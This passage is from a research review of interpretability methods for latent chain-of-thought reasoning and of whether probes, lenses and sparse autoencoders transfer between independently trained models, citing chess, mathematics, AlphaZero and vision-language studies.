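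Some evidence suggests that the decoded thoughts are connected to the answers. C was already higher for correct answers than for wrong ones before the reward stage, and rewarding only consistency and format raised average accuracy by 0.9 points. To test whether the connection is causal, researchers could replace a thought with one that decodes to a different equation and check whether the answer changes to match.

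The decoder also makes alien representations unlikely here. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats such decoders as a way to keep latent thoughts meaningful, because training on the final answer alone does not guarantee that the thoughts correspond to reasoning steps.

### One chess model before and after reward

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested how much one model relied on its continuous thoughts before and after reinforcement learning. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, first learned to explain chess positions in five written sections before naming a move. A curriculum like Coconut's then replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. The other three sections stayed in words, so the model could still do much of its reasoning there.

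Kshirsagar then trained it with GRPO for 150 steps. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate earned −1. Any other move earned

exp(−loss / 120)

where the loss is how much worse the move is than the best one found by Stockfish, a chess engine, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that is half a pawn worse earns 0.66, and one that is two pawns worse earns 0.19.

On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to none. The model matched Stockfish's first choice 10% of the time before and 9% after, so it didn't find better moves.

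To see whether the thoughts contributed to this improvement, Kshirsagar replaced them in five ways, and later repeated the tests of the reward-trained model on 1,000 positions. The table gives the share of legal moves:

| What fills the four thought positions | Before reward | After reward | After reward, 1,000 positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
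| one average vector for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

(The second column starts at 58% and not 61% because of small numerical differences between runs.)

The content of the thoughts hardly mattered at either stage. After reward training, the model still chose the same move on 92% of boards when one average vector replaced all its thoughts. The improvement in move legality must therefore come from elsewhere in the network.

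Kshirsagar also concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption, but the evidence for this is weaker. With zeros, the model kept 2% of its legal moves before reward training and 16% after, which was the only significant difference between the two stages. But its rate of legal moves fell by slightly more percentage points after training (49) than before (47). Zeros also seem to damage the model generally, since only 19% of its outputs on the 1,000 positions then had the required format.

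### A lens on the chess thoughts

Kshirsagar fitted a Jacobian lens to the reward-trained model and first tried it on written chess analysis. At layer 28, it identified the next piece named in the text about 94% of the time, while the plain logit lens almost never did. On the continuous thoughts, the same lens returned mostly incoherent tokens, which were similar for every board.

The lens works on written text, which makes its failure on thoughts more informative but doesn't fully explain it. The thoughts may encode their content differently, as the conjecture predicts.

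Kshirsagar found an average cosine similarity of 0.992 between thoughts at the same position for different boards. This comparison doesn't rely on a lens, and it suggests that there was little to decode. A large shared component could still hide small differences between boards, which a linear probe might find after the average is subtracted. But the model doesn't seem to need those differences, since the average vector worked equally well.

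The cosine was also 0.992 before reinforcement learning, so reward can't have made the thoughts uniform. They became uniform earlier, while the model was learning to imitate written explanations. Reward could do little to change them, because Kshirsagar's training adjusted the model only through the words that followed the thoughts. This could change the weights that produce the thoughts as a side effect, but it didn't directly train the thoughts to lead to better answers.

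In a second run, Kshirsagar let the reward influence the thoughts directly. At each thought position, the model sampled one of its 20 most likely words and received that word's input vector. Legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%, and 15 false claims of checkmate remained. Kshirsagar says the run's approximate gradient may have made learning harder. Because every thought was the vector of a real word, this run can't show whether reward produces alien representations either.

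### A similar result with the opposite interpretation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* about Switch, their mathematics model based on Qwen3-8B. Switch controls when it reasons in vectors instead of text by producing one marker to enter this mode and another to leave it. It learned continuous thoughts through a curriculum. They then trained it with GRPO, after which it scored 79.3% on MATH-500.

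Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to its thoughts. The top token was always the exit marker. At the first thought, the tokens below it sometimes fitted the problem, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry question. At later thoughts, the model gave the exit marker almost all the probability, and would have exited if the software hadn't forced it to continue for several steps. The researchers caution that the lens results are only qualitative.

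Yang and colleagues then changed the thoughts on problems where the model had reasoned in vectors and answered correctly. Replacing the thoughts with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, replacing them with random vectors of the same length cut it to 90.5%, and skipping them cut it to 81.0%. They conclude that the thoughts play an important role that is specific to the problem.

The random vectors suggest otherwise, because they contain nothing about the problem and the model still answered nine out of ten questions correctly. Some of the remaining loss is probably also an artefact of choosing only problems the model had solved, since any change could then lower the score but not raise it. The percentages would fit a sample of just 21 problems, with random vectors changing two answers and skipping changing four. As in the chess model, the large effect comes from zeros, which did not appear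 in either model's training.

Yang and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to predict whether the next token would be the entry marker. Its accuracy at the last layer was 91.9% before reinforcement learning and 88.4% after. A probe can therefore detect when the model is about to start reasoning in vectors, which might be useful for monitoring, but not what the vectors contain.

### What nobody has tested yet

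The studies differ in whether the reward could shape the thoughts directly:

| Study | What the model feeds back | Before the reward stage | Reward shapes the thoughts directly | Tool applied to the thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butt and colleagues | noisy mixture of word vectors | ordinary chat model | yes | none |
| *Latent-GRPO* | mixture of word vectors | thoughts learned from solutions | yes | none |
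| You and colleagues | last hidden state | Coconut or CODI | yes | none |
| Zheng and Lee | vector sampled around a learned average | thoughts learned from solutions | yes | trained text decoder |
| Yang and colleagues | last hidden state | thoughts learned from solutions | no | logit lens |
| Kshirsagar, main run | last hidden state | thoughts learned from explanations | no | Jacobian lens |

Both teams that used a lens studied models in which the reward did not act on the thoughts. (Yang and colleagues' abstract describes gradients passing through the latent computation, but they later explain that the thoughts were shaped mainly by the curriculum.) The models that You and colleagues trained would be better candidates, because the reward changed their thoughts and nothing forced those thoughts to resemble words. They began as Coconut and CODI models that researchers have already decoded,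 so someone could apply the same lens before and after the reward stage.

No one seems to have fitted an SAE to reward-trained continuous thoughts, or trained a linear probe to read the intermediate results in them. Every model in the table also began as a text model. The strong form of the conjecture, that reward alone creates the representations, therefore remains untested in language models.

### Chess concepts in a network that never saw text

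Game-playing networks come closer to that condition. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could nevertheless predict many human chess concepts accurately from its hidden states. Many became predictable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

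Nothing in AlphaZero's training encouraged it to represent chess as people do, so the overlap with human concepts probably comes from the game itself. Playing well requires tracking whether the king is safe or the queen is under attack. Reward alone can therefore produce states that represent familiar concepts, at least in a small domain whose rules people understand well.

Probes for game concepts need to be compared with probes trained on the raw board, because some concepts are easy to calculate from the board. Material balance, for example, is a weighted count of the pieces, so a linear probe could find it in the input even if the network had learned nothing. A concept is more informative if a probe can predict it from the hidden states but not from the board.

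In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward. For each square, they fitted linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did better on the agent's hidden states than on the raw board. Adding a probe's vector to the hidden states could also change the agent's route, which shows that the agent used this information to choose its moves.

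All of these probes were refitted tools. A probe fitted on a language model could not run on AlphaZero, whose hidden states have a different size and represent a board instead of a sentence.

A logit lens can't return words for AlphaZero because the network has no vocabulary. Its output layers score moves and estimate who will win. Applying them to an earlier hidden state might show which move scores highest at that depth, but not why. A tuned lens would have the same limitation. An SAE avoids this problem because it doesn't need a vocabulary.

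### Concepts without a name

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers first compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features absent from the human ones. They then used versions of AlphaZero from earlier in its training to select complex positions, and used those positions to extract directions in its hidden states without human labels.

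Since these directions had no names, the researchers explained each one with example positions and the moves AlphaZero chose in them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the examples and got better at solving positions involving the same concept. The sample is small, and practice alone may account for some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to use a concept from a reward-trained network even if no word exists for it.

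This way of decoding a network takes far more work than applying a lens. It needs experts who can recognise what the examples have in common and a task that can test whether those experts have understood, and chess provides both. The researchers also searched only for concepts that lie along a single direction. They note that others may be nonlinear and that one plan may combine several concepts.

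## Do independently trained models share features that a tool can follow?

A frozen tool can be as unusable on another developer's language model as it is on AlphaZero. To use the tool anyway, a researcher needs a map from the new model's states to the old model's coordinates, which can only work if the two models have enough in common.

"These models share representations" can mean any of three claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others:

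| Claim | How researchers test it | What it would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models treat the same inputs as similar | compare distances between inputs, or nearest neighbours | nothing directly, but it suggests that a map may exist |
| Both models have the same features | fit an SAE on each and pair up the features | reusing the labels of features |
| A simple map connects their hidden states | fit the map, then try a tool or the rest of a network on the mapped states | reusing the tool itself |

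If the dot products between all pairs of inputs were exactly the same in two models, a rotation would map one model's states onto the other's. Real models agree only partly, and a probe can then transfer between them even if many inputs have different nearest neighbours in each. Suppose two models match except that one stretches a single direction tenfold. Many inputs would have new nearest neighbours, but a linear map could undo the stretch, so a probe moved through the map would work as before.

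### Do two models agree on which inputs are alike?

Huh et al. (2024) conjecture in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality, regardless of their training data and objective. They argue that an image and its caption describe the same scene, and that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations of that scene will work for all of them.

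They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions, using a score called mutual k-nearest neighbours:

score = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Here N_image(i) is the set of k images that a vision model places closest to image i, N_text(i) is the set of k captions that a language model places closest to caption i, and k is 10. More capable language models agreed better with vision models.

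The scores are low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one such pair, which means the models shared 1.35 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 out of ten.

Some similarity measures also give high scores to unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that longer hidden states inflate many measures, and that reporting the best pair of layers gives deeper models more chances to score well. They recomputed the scores after shuffling the captions, and counted only the part of each real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. With this correction, the correlation between language ability and CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Gröger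 and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree only coarsely on which items are neighbours. In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be any other vehicle. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly large collections, so the measure doesn't cause the drop. The image–text score also stayed stable when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange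 the details differently.

Koepke and colleagues also reported that agreement stops rising with ability in recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. When they used careful human-written captions, agreement again rose with MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.66), and the trend held when they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. But they used only 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results don't answer the objection about large collections.

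Images and text are the hardest case. Comparisons between language models are more relevant to moving a tool from one language model to another. Six language models from several families ranked the similarities among captions of the same kind of object almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But a safety probe depends on one contrast, such as honest versus deceptive, and that contrast may contribute very little to an overall similarity score.

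### Features that change with the seed

Comparing SAE features across models is only informative if an SAE fitted twice on the same model finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature with exactly one feature in the other SAE so as to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

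Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Some of the unshared features were still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer, often foreign, words.

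Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features were more stable, reappearing on average in about 75% of the other runs. Their SAEs were smaller, with about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs overlap more.

Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones mattered little individually. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run, though the SAEs represented it with different axes.

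A mismatch between the features of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. If two SAEs trained on the same model share 42% of their features, and SAEs trained on two different models share 40%, the mismatch between the models could come entirely from the SAEs.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, measured this baseline in a comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Mamba is a recurrent network: it has no attention, and instead keeps a memory of fixed size that it updates at every token. For each Pythia feature, the team looked for the feature in the other set whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens:

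| What differs between the two sets of SAEs | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| the SAEs' random seed | 0.81 |
| the SAEs and the Pythia model's random seed | 0.76 |
| the SAEs and the architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from 1 already appears when both sets come from the same model, and switching to Mamba lowers the score by only 0.02 more than switching to another Pythia. The true drop may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidates for each match. Both models learned from the same text and use the same tokenizer, so the result shows the effect of changing the architecture but doesn't test the effect of changing the data.

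The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for deception would probably be among the harder ones to match between models.

Features might also differ one by one but still form the same overall pattern. To test this, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features whose activity correlated and then compared how each model arranges its half of the pairs. They used two measures. SVCCA looks for the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate best, and RSA compares the distances between features. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they got:

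| Measure | Paired features | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

These scores describe the features that matched best. Before measuring, Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that were active mainly on punctuation or blanks, pairs with no common keyword among their top tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner, which typically left about 20%. Still, a high SVCCA score with a low RSA score suggests that the models are related by a more general linear map than a rotation, because a rotation would preserve distances.

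### Moving a tool through a fitted map

To move a probe from model A to model B, a researcher can run the same texts through both and fit a matrix M and a vector m so that h_A ≈ M h_B + m. The old probe then becomes

w·(M h_B + m) + c = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·m + c)

which is an ordinary linear probe on model B. Fitting the map takes pairs of hidden states but no labels, which would be a great help with a deception probe. The risk is that a map fitted on ordinary text may be inaccurate along a direction that rarely varies in such text, and deception could easily be one. An SAE also needs a second map, to carry its reconstruction back to model B.

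Researchers often test such maps by stitching. They run an input through the early layers of one network, apply a fitted affine map, and pass the result to the later layers of another network. Huh and colleagues review several successes. In one, two vision models trained on different photo collections still performed well when stitched together. In another, a single linear map was enough to connect a vision model to a language model, which then captioned images.

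If a stitched network performs well, its later layers can use the information that the map passes to them. But researchers usually fit the map on the task itself, so it may carry only what that task needs. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that every feature is where a tool looks for it.

McCann's experiment on nine Pythia models tested a tool more directly. After a fitted rotation, a frozen SAE from one model reconstructed the other models' states well, but its features' activity matched only loosely across models, so its labels could not be trusted. The models also shared their data and architecture, unlike models from different developers.

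Koepke and colleagues cite two attempts to connect embedding models, which turn each input into one vector for search and comparison. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between such models without matched inputs, and Gupta and colleagues (2026) connected independently trained image–text models with a rotation. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to real-world data. Embedding models also don't generate text, so neither result shows what would happen to a probe or an SAE applied to a chatbot's middle layers.

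Researchers should test a tool after moving it to a new model, even when the mapped states closely match the real ones. They should test a probe on labelled examples from the new model, even if only a few exist. For a steering direction, which they add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, they should check that it works better than a random direction of the same length.

### Refitted tools on recurrent networks

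Refitting a tool on each new model removes the need for a map between models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried this on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* The tools need no redesign because both architectures, like transformers, have layers that add to a residual stream.

The tuned lens worked much as it does on transformers. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. On Mamba, the logit lens was especially poor in the early layers, where it returned the input token. The Mamba models use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, so a token that the early layers have barely processed decodes to itself.

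Probes also worked on Mamba, which Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right answers when it contained "Alice". Probes fitted only on easy questions with "Alice" could pick out the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob", with an AUROC above 0.70. Probes on a transformer trained on the same text gave similar results.

Steering was somewhat weaker on Mamba, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 on the matching transformer. Paulo and colleagues also steered the models through their recurrent memory. Steering the residual stream and the memory together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the memory.

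That memory has no counterpart in a transformer, and Barez and colleagues say that work on transformers has not addressed how it stores and updates information. When a text contains "A B … A", language models tend to predict B. Using patching, Wang and colleagues found that Mamba does this with much the same algorithm as a transformer, but writes the information about B into its memory one token late. A researcher who checked the memory only at B would miss it.

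### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Both refitting and mapping require the new model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give outside users of their closed models. Outsiders can only study an open model and hope that the findings carry over to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether they do, using only the probabilities that some companies provide.

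For a true-or-false question, let z be the normalised final hidden state and v the difference between the unembedding's directions for "true" and "false". Then

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·v

Suppose a linear map A connects the two models, so that z_closed ≈ A z_open, and is also consistent with the answers, so that Aᵀv_closed ≈ c v_open for some number c. Then ℓ_closed ≈ c ℓ_open, and changes in ℓ must be proportional too. Outsiders can measure ℓ for both models without seeing the closed model's hidden states. If the values are not proportional, no accurate map of this kind exists, though the models could still be similar in looser ways.

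Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They first compared ℓ across questions, then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much ℓ changed. The table shows the median r² over pairs of models, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on which sentences matter |
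| --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "true", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "false", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the models' agreement on answers in the first row comes from both answering correctly, which makes it look much higher than their agreement on reasons. The agreement on answers shrinks when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer. Agreement on which sentences matter is more robust but still moderate, and it fell to 0.168 when the team deleted single words instead of sentences.

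Similar internals were a poor guide to how models behaved. The average attention given to each sentence was strongly correlated across the open models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the effect that deleting a sentence had on another model (0.002). The size of the change in the final hidden state was also similar across models (0.843), but how far that change pointed towards one answer was not (0.201).

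An open model can still be useful on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified that sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for picking a sentence by word overlap. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Choosing questions on which Qwen was confident did not help.

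These tests measure which parts of the input matter, so they don't show whether an SAE feature or a deception probe would transfer. They also require probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose developers don't report them.

### Image tokens inside a language model

Many systems that answer questions about pictures are stitched networks. A separately trained vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a small connector maps that vector into the language model's input, where it takes the place of a word. Because the language model then processes hidden states that come from pixels, these systems are a good test of whether text-based tools work on states that don't come from text.

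Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, built nine such systems from three language models and three vision encoders. They trained only the connector, on image captions, and left both networks frozen. They also studied six existing systems. To read an image token, they compared the logit lens with two methods that search for similar vectors:

1. The embedding lens searches the input vectors of words.
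2. LatentLens searches the hidden states of words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored hidden states from eight layers. For a patch that shows a clock tower, the closest state might be that of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 then judged whether any of the top five words matched the patch or something else in the image. Its judgments agreed fairly well with human judgments. Averaged over all 15 systems and all layers, the logit lens made 24% of image tokens readable, the embedding lens 32% and LatentLens 68%. The logit lens did better in late layers, where it reached 60 to 80% on one of the three language models. A tuned lens did not improve the results.

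LatentLens may lead partly because it can only return words from image captions, while the logit lens can return anything in the model's vocabulary, including word fragments and punctuation. A fairer comparison would restrict both to the same words.

Unlike LatentLens, the logit lens and the tuned lens return a likely next word, which need not describe the image patch. For a picture of the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". Image tokens also seem to skip the early stages of processing. Even at the input, they most resembled text states from the middle of the language model, often from layer 8 or 16. A tuned lens fitted on text would therefore apply the wrong correction to image tokens in the first layers, because its maps for those layers were fitted to states that still resemble single words.

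One of the three encoders, DINOv2, was trained on images without any text, and its tokens were about as readable as those of the other two. The connector had learned to turn DINOv2's vectors into something the language model could describe, so the original vectors need not have resembled words. But a purely linear connector gave similar results, so the conversion didn't have to be complex.

LatentLens did worse on some larger systems, with only 33 to 35% of tokens readable in two models of 32 and 34 billion parameters. Krojer and colleagues also didn't test whether the words LatentLens returns affect the systems' answers. They suggest trying it on continuous thoughts. CODI's seemingly empty thoughts would be a good place to start, because LatentLens doesn't need the unembedding that turns them into random characters.
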